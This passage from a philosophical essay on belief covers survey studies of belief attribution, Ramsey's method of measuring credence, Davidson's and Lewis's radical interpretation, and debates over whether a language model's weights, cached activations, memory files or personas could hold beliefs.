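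A much larger study suggests that words can outweigh conduct. *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose et al., 2017) reports answers from 5,788 people in 22 countries. They read about Don, who has been married for ten years when a car crash injures his brain. In one version, his later behaviour is consistent with the belief in question, and in the other it is inconsistent. People still attributed the belief to him when his behaviour was inconsistent with it. Don's story and Juliet's differ in too many ways to show why people reacted differently, but together the results count against the idea that people ordinarily attribute beliefs always by conduct or always by words.

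In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested whether people distinguish kinds of belief. They gave 383 American adults stories such as that of Adam, who hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a charity. In one version, Adam thinks John is innocent because of the evidence he has, and would change his mind if he saw strong evidence of guilt. In the other, he wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting John's guilt whatever the evidence. In stories like the second, the odds that participants would choose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high, and the odds that they would say the character "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it were about 2.7 times as high. They were also more likely to treat the belief as all-or-nothing than as a matter of probability. Differences in how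 certain the characters seemed did not explain these results.

Levy attributes such differences in wording to what people believe, not to the kind of attitude they have. That can't fully explain the difference here, because Adam believes the same thing in both versions. Vesga and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which one woman rejects aspirin because it has never worked for her and another because her church teaches that only prayer heals. Participants chose "thinks" 62% of the time for reasons like the first woman's, and "believes" 74% of the time for religious reasons. What someone believes probably matters too, since most participants chose "believes" in both versions of the stories about loyalty and similar values.

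These studies contrast beliefs based on evidence with beliefs that serve loyalty or faith, which is not the contrast between Juliet's words and her habits. They suggest that people recognise more than one kind of belief, but they don't specifically support Dennett's or Frankish's division. People may instead have a single concept of belief and think that Adam's loyalty masks his ability to respond to evidence.

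Surveys can settle some questions about usage. Philosophers have often defended the claim that knowledge requires belief by saying that there is no convincing counterexample, and they can't assume this once many people accept several. But asking people what they would say can't show whether Juliet has one state or two. Jenson points out that people naturally expect a child's hair to blend the parents' colours, and that Mendel's experiments with peas showed that heredity doesn't work like that.

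Vesga and colleagues suggest a less direct use for surveys. We attribute beliefs partly to predict behaviour, so if people distinguish two kinds of belief, they may be tracking a real difference. In their third study, 740 people predicted which of two characters had done something. In one example, the first character says flatly that there is alien life on earth, and the second says there is a 98% chance of it. Participants thought the first was more likely both to become a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts and to donate $1,000 anonymously to research on threats from aliens, but the difference was larger for the public role. The characters were invented, so the study couldn't check whether these predictions were right. Researchers would have to compare what real people say with what they later do.

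## How can beliefs be inferred from behaviour?

A single action rarely shows much about what a person believes because, as Chisholm pointed out, the same action can come from very different combinations of belief and desire.

### One umbrella, two beliefs

Suppose people carry an umbrella whenever the harm they expect from going without one is greater than the nuisance of carrying it:

> carry the umbrella if *p* × *L* > *c*

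Suppose a person carries an umbrella when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how likely they think rain is, *L* is how bad it would be to get wet, and *c* is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, which we can set at 1. A woman in a silk suit thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, and getting wet would be four times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella. A man in an old coat thinks the chance is 0.6, but getting wet would be only twice as bad for him. Both carry umbrellas, since 0.3 × 4 and 0.6 × 2 both equal 1.2. Someone watching them can't tell that the man thinks rain is twice as likely as the woman does.

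Knowing what they want would narrow down their beliefs but not determine them. An observer who learned that *L* is 4 for the woman could infer only that she puts the chance of rain above 0.25. Giving them heavier and heavier umbrellas wouldn't distinguish them either, because both would leave the umbrella at home once the nuisance passed 1.2. The observer would learn that *p* times *L* is 1.2 for each of them, but not the value of *p* or *L*.

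To separate them, the observer needs a choice that depends on whether it rains but not on how bad it is to get wet. The observer could offer a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If the man and woman care only about their average winnings, she will pay up to 30p for it and he will pay up to 60p. The observer can then return to the umbrellas and calculate that *L* is 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4 for her and 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 for him. Heyes and Dickinson's test for rats similarly changes the value of the food separately from what the lever does.

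### Ramsey's method

Many philosophers and economists define a credence, or degree of belief, by bets like this one. But money is a poor measure of what people want. A pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and some people enjoy gambling while others refuse to do it. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure belief and desire together without using money.

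Morelli (2025), in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, explains that Ramsey thought of the strength of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", rather than as a feeling. For example, Ramsey showed his belief that the Cambridge Union was in Bridge Street by turning that way without thinking when he wanted a library book.

With a coin and some prizes, the method goes roughly like this:

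1. Find a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin in the next room landed heads. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral".
2. Check that the person's credence in it is 0.5. Suppose she prefers dinner out to a cup of coffee. Offer her either dinner if the coin landed heads and coffee if tails, or coffee if heads and dinner if tails. If she doesn't mind which, her credence in heads is 0.5.
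3. Use the coin to measure her desires. Let coffee be worth 0 and dinner 10. If she would be just as happy with a cinema ticket as with dinner on heads and coffee on tails, the ticket is worth 5. Putting the ticket in place of dinner then identifies a prize worth 2.5, and so on.
4. Use these values to measure her belief about rain. Find a prize that she would be just as happy to have for certain as to have dinner if it rains and coffee if it doesn't.

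The second step works because of some simple algebra, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* also covers. If *x* is her credence in heads, and dinner and coffee are worth *d* and *k*, then finding the two offers equally good means that *xd* + (1 − *x*)*k* = *xk* + (1 − *x*)*d*. This simplifies to (2*x* − 1)(*d* − *k*) = 0. Since she prefers dinner, *d* − *k* isn't 0, so *x* must be 0.5. The last step uses a similar equation:

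> credence in rain = (value of the certain prize − value of coffee) ÷ (value of dinner − value of coffee)

The woman in the silk suit would accept a certain prize worth 3 instead of a gamble on the weather with prizes worth 10 or 0, so her degree of belief that she would win the gamble is (3 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.3. The man would accept no less than 6, so his is 0.6. The prizes must be worth the same in any weather, which rules out a picnic.

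The method assumes that the person chooses whatever has the highest expected value and that her preferences stay the same through a long series of offers. Morelli notes that Ramsey regarded this psychology as only an approximation to the truth. The offers also mustn't change her mind about the weather, as they might if she suspected that the person making them had seen a forecast. Finally, there has to be an ethically neutral proposition in which her credence is exactly 0.5, although Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that avoids this requirement.

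If someone doesn't meet these assumptions, the arithmetic still produces a number, but it may not measure anything in her mind. Ramsey moved away from the psychological reading in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated the numbers as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Starting without a shared language

Ramsey's method also requires the person to understand the offers, which is a problem if nobody knows her language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin in that situation, and called the task "radical interpretation".

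Davidson's interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes, just as carrying an umbrella depends on belief and desire. Suppose a speaker agrees to "gavo" whenever it is raining. She may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is snowing and mistake rain for snow every time. Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) concludes that the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and uses decision theory as a model for how to do it.

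The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It favours translating "gavo" as "it is raining", because the alternative would mean the speaker is wrong about something she can plainly see.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) set a similar problem about a man called Karl, but allowed much more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including his movements, his history, the particles he is made of, and what he would do in other circumstances, and must work out from these what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis used this imagined interpreter to ask what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and not another, rather than to propose a practical method.

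Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy as well as possible:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for his evidence and upbringing |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other |
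| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | Unless he has a reason to deceive or keep secrets, what he is disposed to say matches what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Charity can help us interpret the umbrella example. If the man and the woman have both read a forecast giving a 30% chance of rain and know nothing else about the weather, charity is a reason to give them both a credence of 0.3. The man must then mind getting wet more than we supposed. But if he distrusts forecasts for no good reason, this interpretation is wrong, and we could discover the mistake by making him Ramsey's offers.

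Lewis thought that Davidson's approach relied too much on language. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, and only then to work out what his words mean. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead stresses that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's can also use facts about what is inside Karl. Lewis does allow such evidence, but none of the six principles mentions Karl's brain. An interpreter who followed them strictly would use the physical facts to establish what Karl does, what he would do and what evidence he has had, and would otherwise have little use for knowing the position of every neuron.

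### Predicting from the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism starts from how we predict behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three "stances" we can take when predicting what someone will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature, for example to predict a diver's path through the air. From the design stance, we assume that something will work as it should, and predict, for example, that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires and predict that the person will act rationally on them.

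Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. These movements would look unrelated if we described them only in terms of physics and physiology, but they form a pattern if we suppose she believes that a hurricane may be coming. According to Dennett, to have a belief is to behave in complex ways that fit such a pattern. He accepts that a sophisticated enough chess computer would then have beliefs, if the easiest way to predict its moves was to suppose that it wanted to protect its queen and thought its opponent wouldn't sacrifice a rook for a pawn.

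### When more than one interpretation fits

A few bets could have supplied the evidence that the observer of the umbrellas lacked. But Davidson and Dennett think that in some cases two incompatible interpretations would fit equally well no matter how much evidence we had, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine.

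Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. The woman minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella, but we could just as well have rated carrying it 10 and getting wet 40, as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Lewis also accepted that two sets of grammatical rules might give all of Karl's sentences the same meanings while analysing their parts differently.

A more interesting kind of indeterminacy arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises are equally good. Lewis's example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Juliet, the professor whose grading doesn't match her egalitarian opinions, seems to be another. The Manifestation principle supports attributing to her the belief she defends in debates, but her treatment of students makes more sense if she believes the opposite. An interpretationist could therefore agree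 with Schwitzgebel that she is in between believing and not believing.

Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could differ about Karl's beliefs and both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that the list was missing a principle. He introduced this view with the word "Credo", and it is more a declaration of faith than an argument. But nobody had produced a convincing example of two such interpretations, and in practice an interpreter with two good theories of someone can usually look for a situation in which the theories predict different choices.

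### Does it matter what is inside?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, and he may not have a brain, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points and that tax returns are normally due on 15 April.

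Schwitzgebel defends this reaction in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism about belief is the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the underlying machinery. Behaviourists are superficialists who count only outward behaviour, so on their view a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted as a believer would. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences and tendencies to draw conclusions, but not brain states or the details of how a mind processes information. On his view, a being that behaved like Rudolfo but had no experiences would at best be an in-between case of belief, though he calls what it would have "belief*".

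Part of the defence is about what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose that Trina and Jordan would both say plaid dungarees are hideous, feel revolted by a pair and think less of a friend who wore them. But Jordan's mind works quite differently inside, so a philosopher insists that Trina *believes* dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. Anyone buying them birthday presents would want a word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks this word would be more useful than one that applied only to Trina, and that it captures what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief".

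This argument is persuasive about birthday presents, but people have other purposes. A psychologist who wants to know how Trina's opinion formed, or how to change it, may get little help from a word that also applies to Jordan.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that the science of belief needs inner representations. Their complaint is that dispositions only restate what representations explain:

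- **Sorting cards.** People make a pile of spades and clubs faster, and with fewer mistakes, than a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though the piles are identical. If people represent the task in a sentence-like form, the second representation contains extra negations to process. A dispositionalist can report that one belief about the task makes people slower, but not why.
- **Two names for one thing.** Someone can believe that Mark Twain was a novelist without believing that Samuel Clemens was, although they were the same man. Two representations can stand for one man without the thinker realising it.
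- **Changing one's mind after lying.** In an experiment of 1959, people spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose, and the researchers then asked them to tell others that it was fun. Those who received $1 for this later said they had enjoyed the task more than those who received $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that $1 was too little to justify a lie, which conflicted with people's belief that they were good. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.
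- **Unconscious inference.** After people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", flashing a 3 too briefly for them to notice it made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. This suggests that the mind applies a rule to the structure of the sentence.

Like Ryle, they hold that a disposition leads to action only when some event triggers it. But if an active representation is the event that leads Trina to put the dungarees back, they think the representation does what belief is supposed to do.

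Representations might also help to distinguish stored beliefs from tacit ones. All else being equal, remembering that there are eight planets should be faster than working out that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that speed alone can mislead. Remembering an old password may take longer than deciding whether there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush, even for someone who has never considered that question.

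In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) replies by comparing belief to extraversion. Something inside extraverts must explain why they seek company, but the need for an explanation doesn't show that every extravert has an inner switch set to "E". Schwitzgebel thinks it is equally unproven that everyone who believes a proposition stores a representation of that proposition. If it turned out that they did, a dispositionalist could accept this without making it part of what "belief" means.

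Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already considered the comparison with personality. They grant that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that they won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, but deny that conscientiousness is part of the mechanism that gets the dishes washed. Schwitzgebel could agree with all of this. The card and number experiments are good evidence that people reason with structured representations, but they aren't evidence about whether Rudolfo does. If he had no such representations, some other mechanism would have to produce his behaviour, and we would still have to decide whether to call him a believer.

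Representationalism also has trouble with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennett. A chess program nearly always tries to bring its queen out early, but no line of its code contains that instruction or quickly implies it. The tendency emerges from many other features of the program. Something similar could happen in a person. If a representationalist counts the tendency as a belief, then a belief no longer requires the right representation. If not, someone could lack the belief but act in every way like a person who has it.

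For someone trying to infer beliefs, the two views differ less than one might expect. Even if a belief is only a pattern of dispositions, no observer sees the whole pattern, because most of it concerns situations that never arise. A superficialist therefore has good reason to study the internal workings of a person or machine as well as its behaviour, since this may be the best way to predict what it would do in those situations.

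### Believing everything that follows

Interpreters who assume that people are rational also face the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard theory of credences, a rational person must be at least as confident of a proposition as of anything that entails it. A rational person who was certain of the axioms of arithmetic would therefore be certain of every theorem. Even a trivial belief has endless consequences. Chalmers notes that someone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*.

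The same problem arises if we describe a belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker does. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would be the same as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, and a small child who had one would have the other. Stalnaker answers that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, though few philosophers agree. On his view, a child can know that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without knowing that "the cosine of 0 is 1" does.

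Logicians have tried to separate what a person believes from what follows from those beliefs. In "A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief" (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque called the first *explicit* belief and the second *implicit* belief. Implicit belief in this sense goes far beyond tacit belief, because it includes consequences that nobody could work out in a lifetime.

Levesque modelled explicit belief with "situations", which, unlike possible worlds, can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. A person explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that her beliefs allow. She implicitly believes whatever is true in all the complete and consistent worlds that fit those situations. She need not explicitly believe "either it is raining in Lima or it isn't", because some situations contain no information about Lima.

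Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern pointed out a weakness in "Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning" (1988). Suppose a woman explicitly believes that today is Wednesday, and that if today is Wednesday, the chemist's is shut. In Levesque's logic, she can fail to believe that the chemist's is shut only if her beliefs allow a situation in which today both is and isn't Wednesday. But people often fail to put two beliefs together without being confused in that way. Fagin and Halpern proposed a simpler definition:

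> *Bφ* if and only if *Lφ* and *Aφ*

A person explicitly believes *φ* (*B*) if and only if she implicitly believes it (*L*) and is aware of it (*A*). Her beliefs about Wednesday and the chemist's leave only one possibility, that today is Wednesday and the chemist's is shut. She therefore implicitly believes that it is shut. But suppose that the sentences she is aware of are only these two:

- Today is Wednesday.
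- If today is Wednesday, the chemist's is shut.

"The chemist's is shut" isn't on the list, so she doesn't explicitly believe it. If a friend asks whether the chemist's is open, the sentence goes on the list and she then explicitly believes it, though she has learned nothing new about the shop.

"Aware" has a special meaning here. The woman already has the idea of the chemist's being shut, since it is part of her belief about Wednesdays. A sentence can also be on the list when she isn't thinking about it, so explicit belief isn't the same as occurrent belief. Fagin and Halpern left the notion open, so being aware could mean having the necessary concepts, or being able to work out the answer within a certain time. The formula therefore describes the limits of someone's reasoning only once we have decided what belongs on the list, and we need psychology to decide that.

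Suppose an observer sees the woman walk to the chemist's on a Wednesday and rattle the locked door. An ideal reasoner who wanted to buy something would do this only if she had forgotten what day it was or didn't know that the shop closed early on Wednesdays. But the woman may have believed that it was Wednesday and that the shop closed early on Wednesdays, and never put the two together. To find out, the observer could ask her what day it is and when the shop closes. If she answers both correctly and then groans, she probably had both beliefs when she set out.

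## What in a language model could count as a belief?

We can ask the woman at the chemist's what she believes, and we know that she is the believer. A language model also answers questions, but it isn't obvious what the believer would be or which part of the system would hold a belief.

### What lasts and what doesn't

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

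Training fixes the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes by applying the weights to a particular text. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a model continuing the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". A mechanism called attention carries information from the position of "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There the model combines the two names and retrieves what its weights store about the man, including his sport. Attention then carries this information to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

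A language model caches some of its activations for every earlier token. These include keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the information itself. Each new token produces queries, and the better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the model uses. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these key-value pairs (8 key-value heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens).

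A model's context is the text it can use in this way, and an instance is a model together with its context. The weights outlast any conversation, the context lasts about as long as the conversation, and most other activations matter only for a moment.

Chalmers suggests that a neural network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations. While a model is answering a question about cheese, its belief that Paris is the capital of France would then be in the weights, much as a person still holds that belief while asleep. The belief would become occurrent when someone asked the model about France.

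### A fact that only the conversation contains

Suppose a user mentions that she is allergic to walnuts, then spends an hour asking about her tax return. When she then asks for a cake recipe, the model leaves out walnuts. The information about her allergy was available throughout the conversation but was never in the weights, and the same model will suggest walnuts to someone else.

Under Chalmers's mapping, anything that is only in the activations is occurrent. But during the hour about tax, the cached record of Mara's allergy had little or no effect on what the model wrote. It was more like Kai's belief about snails, which stayed in memory until a video brought it to mind. Chalmers offers the mapping only as a rough guide, and a small change would fix it. Standing beliefs could be in the weights or the cache, and a belief would be occurrent when it affects what the model is computing now.

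That change requires us to call a state active when it affects other states. Bartlett preferred to call a state active when its own properties are changing. By that standard, the cached record of the allergy is never active, even though it influences the recipe, because the model reads it without altering it.

The weights arguably hold something relevant, since they make the model ready to pick up whatever a user mentions, but this readiness is only what Audi called a disposition to believe. Before Mara wrote her message, the model was like the woman with her back to the window.

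Some systems also have a store outside the weights and the context. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's program records observations as English sentences in a file, uses a language model to pick out the relevant ones, and feeds them back to the model to plan the character's day. One character, given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its file. The file is close to a literal belief box, though a sentence in it counts as a belief only because of how the program uses it.

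| Where the information is | How long it lasts | Example | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone retrains the model | Paris is the capital of France | Standing belief |
| Cached activations | The conversation | Mara is allergic to walnuts | Standing belief, soon lost |
| Activations for the current token | A moment | This cake should have no walnuts | Occurrent belief |
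| Memory file | Until someone deletes it | The party is on Valentine's Day | Standing belief, or a note in a diary |

### Model, instance or persona?

Companies start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then train it to behave as an assistant. Because a base model can continue almost any story, it is an odd candidate for having beliefs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what Linda believes. It doesn't follow that the model believes it, any more than a novelist believes what the characters do.

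In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the things we talk to. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers denies that we talk to the model itself, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip serves many users at once.

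The instance is more promising because it has the information about Mara's walnuts. But a service may switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers therefore favours the "thread", a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process the whole transcript again with different weights. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might have ended the line with "habit".

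This is a good reason to think that an unspoken plan belongs to an instance rather than a thread. It is a weaker reason in Mara's case, because her message is in the transcript and any competent model would learn about the allergy by reading it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a new model may recreate some of the old one's states.

Goldstein and Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025) takes an interpretationist approach, on which the believer is whatever we can predict well by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it. Goldstein and Lederman reject the model as the believer for much the same reason as Chalmers, and choose instances instead. They expect an instance to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals in its instructions.

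Beckmann and Butlin reply that this would fail to predict some conversations. Chalmers reports that people write to him about a character he calls Aura, a remarkable conscious being they say they have met through long exchanges with a language model. Nobody has to instruct the model to become Aura. Beckmann and Butlin call such a character a persona if it is stable, recognisable in different conversations, and has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite a study in which Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three, the most important dimension separated roles like the usual assistant from fantastical ones.

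Beckmann and Butlin experimented on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B was behaving like Aura. They altered the cached activations for the model's earlier replies but left the words unchanged. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after it. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that what an instance says about itself can depend on something in the cache that the transcript alone doesn't determine.

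If personas are the believers, there are two ways to count them. On the first, a persona exists only for the part of a conversation in which it is active. Suppose Mara's assistant turns into Aura after Mara has mentioned her allergy. Aura can still leave out the walnuts because the cache covers the whole conversation, so a new believer would begin with an earlier believer's memories. On the second, Aura is a single believer that appears in many conversations. Two users could then tell Aura conflicting things about the same event, and one believer would accept both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that the believer branches across conversations.

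We may not need to attribute every belief to the same kind of holder. Nearly every instance of a model gives the same answer about the capital of France, so attributing that belief to the model does little harm. The belief about walnuts belongs to one instance, whichever persona is active. Aura asserts "I am conscious" and the usual assistant doesn't, so it is more useful to attribute that belief to the persona.

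However, a model can play a role without adopting a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which found that models playing historical figures such as Darwin mostly kept their usual internal representations of what is true. Those representations changed more in models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code. So when a model argues as Darwin would, that is weak evidence that anything in the system believes what he believed.

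### Does any of them believe?

Schwitzgebel thinks that real belief involves conscious experience, and expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. His "belief*" sets that question aside. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that *P* if it meets these conditions:

- It consistently gives *P*, or something equivalent, when someone asks.
- It often brings in *P* where *P* is relevant to something else.
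- It rarely denies *P*, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows.
- It commonly draws conclusions from *P* together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is writing.
- All this is fairly stable unless new evidence against *P* comes up.

The instance talking to Mara has the belief* that she is allergic to walnuts if it also warns her about baklava and still takes the allergy into account after a few more questions. The model as a whole doesn't have this belief*.

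In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought models met these conditions only for common knowledge, such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5's preference between waffles and eggs varied. Newer models have replaced both, so these examples are more useful for showing how to apply the test than for judging today's systems.

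The conditions mention only text, and Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks this leaves out the situations that gave the word "belief" its use. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, and then change their answer, but a model that has only text can't. Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It is natural to speak loosely of what a chatbot "thinks", but the word still needs caveats. Shanahan thinks these caveats matter less as systems become able to see, to fetch web pages and run programs, and finally to control a body. His claim is about when the word is appropriate, and he denies that he meant a metaphysical claim about what language models are.

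By this standard, many systems in use today are well beyond chatbots, since they can look things up and correct themselves. Schwitzgebel describes a still more capable robot that helps nurses. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks who took them. Schwitzgebel expects people to say the robot "believed" the pills were there, and eventually to stop noticing that they have stretched the word's meaning.

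Representationalists look for beliefs in a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of what makes an inner state represent something. They are more cautious about whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require, and find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive.

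Even a clear representation of a proposition need not be a belief, as Linda's story shows. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes four tests. The representation should usually be accurate. It should be coherent, so it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should work the same way across different subjects. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

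Two experiments that Chalmers describes show why several tests are useful. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board. The representation was therefore accurate, and the network used it. But the experiment couldn't test whether such a representation works the same way across subjects, because the network only plays Othello.

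In the other experiment, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But later researchers found that prompting a model edited this way with "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed how the model continued certain phrases more than what it represented about Rome.

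In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever start from what models do. They argue that a system that answers questions knows things, that whatever knows something believes it, and that models therefore have beliefs in the full sense. They also reject a series of objections that models lack something belief requires. The step from knowledge to belief is open to doubt, because people in Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's study were much more willing to say that Juliet knew something than that she believed it. A sceptic could also deny that giving the right answer is enough for knowledge.

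In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko doubts that there is a deep fact about what counts as a belief, even in people. As Schwitzgebel describes it, Posłajko thinks that the ordinary idea of belief takes beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do. If no such states exist, the idea is misleading and needs revision, though it can still be true and useful to say that someone believes something. Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, but Schwitzgebel concludes that an anti-realist should be happy to apply the word "belief" to machines wherever this is convenient. Whether Mara's instance will remember the walnuts, however, doesn't depend on what we choose to call it.

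### Habits, skills or a blend?

Ryle thought that a person with a skill is still learning each time they use it, while a person acting from habit repeats what they did before. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue that some AI systems fit neither description. They contrast habits and skills, which take practice, with the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of glass. A dog has to practise to learn to sit on command, and will lose the ability if nobody ever gives the command again. An old-fashioned chess program that follows fixed rules is like the glass, because it never learns to counter a trick that an opponent keeps using to beat it.

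Their main interest is in systems that learn by reinforcement, which means trying things and receiving rewards or penalties. These systems acquire their abilities through something like practice. Simple ones, such as a program that balances a pole, seem to have habits, and advanced ones, such as the Go program AlphaGo, seem to have skills. But Kasirzadeh and McGeer find that both differ from people in four ways, and call what they have a "blended" ability:

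- **Acquiring it.** Simple systems learn only from the training that engineers give them, and it can be hard to tell which features they have picked up on. But engineers can copy a finished ability to another system at once.
- **Keeping it.** A pianist who stops practising gets worse, while a trained network does not.
- **Reliability.** A network doesn't get tired or nervous, but it may fail in conditions only slightly different from its training, where a person would have no trouble.
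- **Adapting it.** A driver soon gets used to a different car or to driving on the other side of the road. Advanced systems are getting better at this kind of adjustment but often need more training.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer mention text generation only as one example of a complex task, but their argument seems to apply to language models, which companies now train partly by reinforcement. Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, like the structure of glass, so Mara's conversation doesn't change how the model treats the next user. But within her conversation, each reply can take account of earlier replies and any corrections she makes. In Ryle's terms, the instance, but not the model, can modify its performances in the light of earlier ones.

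### Logging a system's thoughts

If a language model has anything like beliefs, it would be useful to read them directly. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would record another system's attitudes over time. A short entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

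No log of a model's attitudes could be complete, because even one belief has endless trivial consequences. Chalmers suggests recording only the occurrent attitudes or the most important ones, or letting people search for the ones they want.

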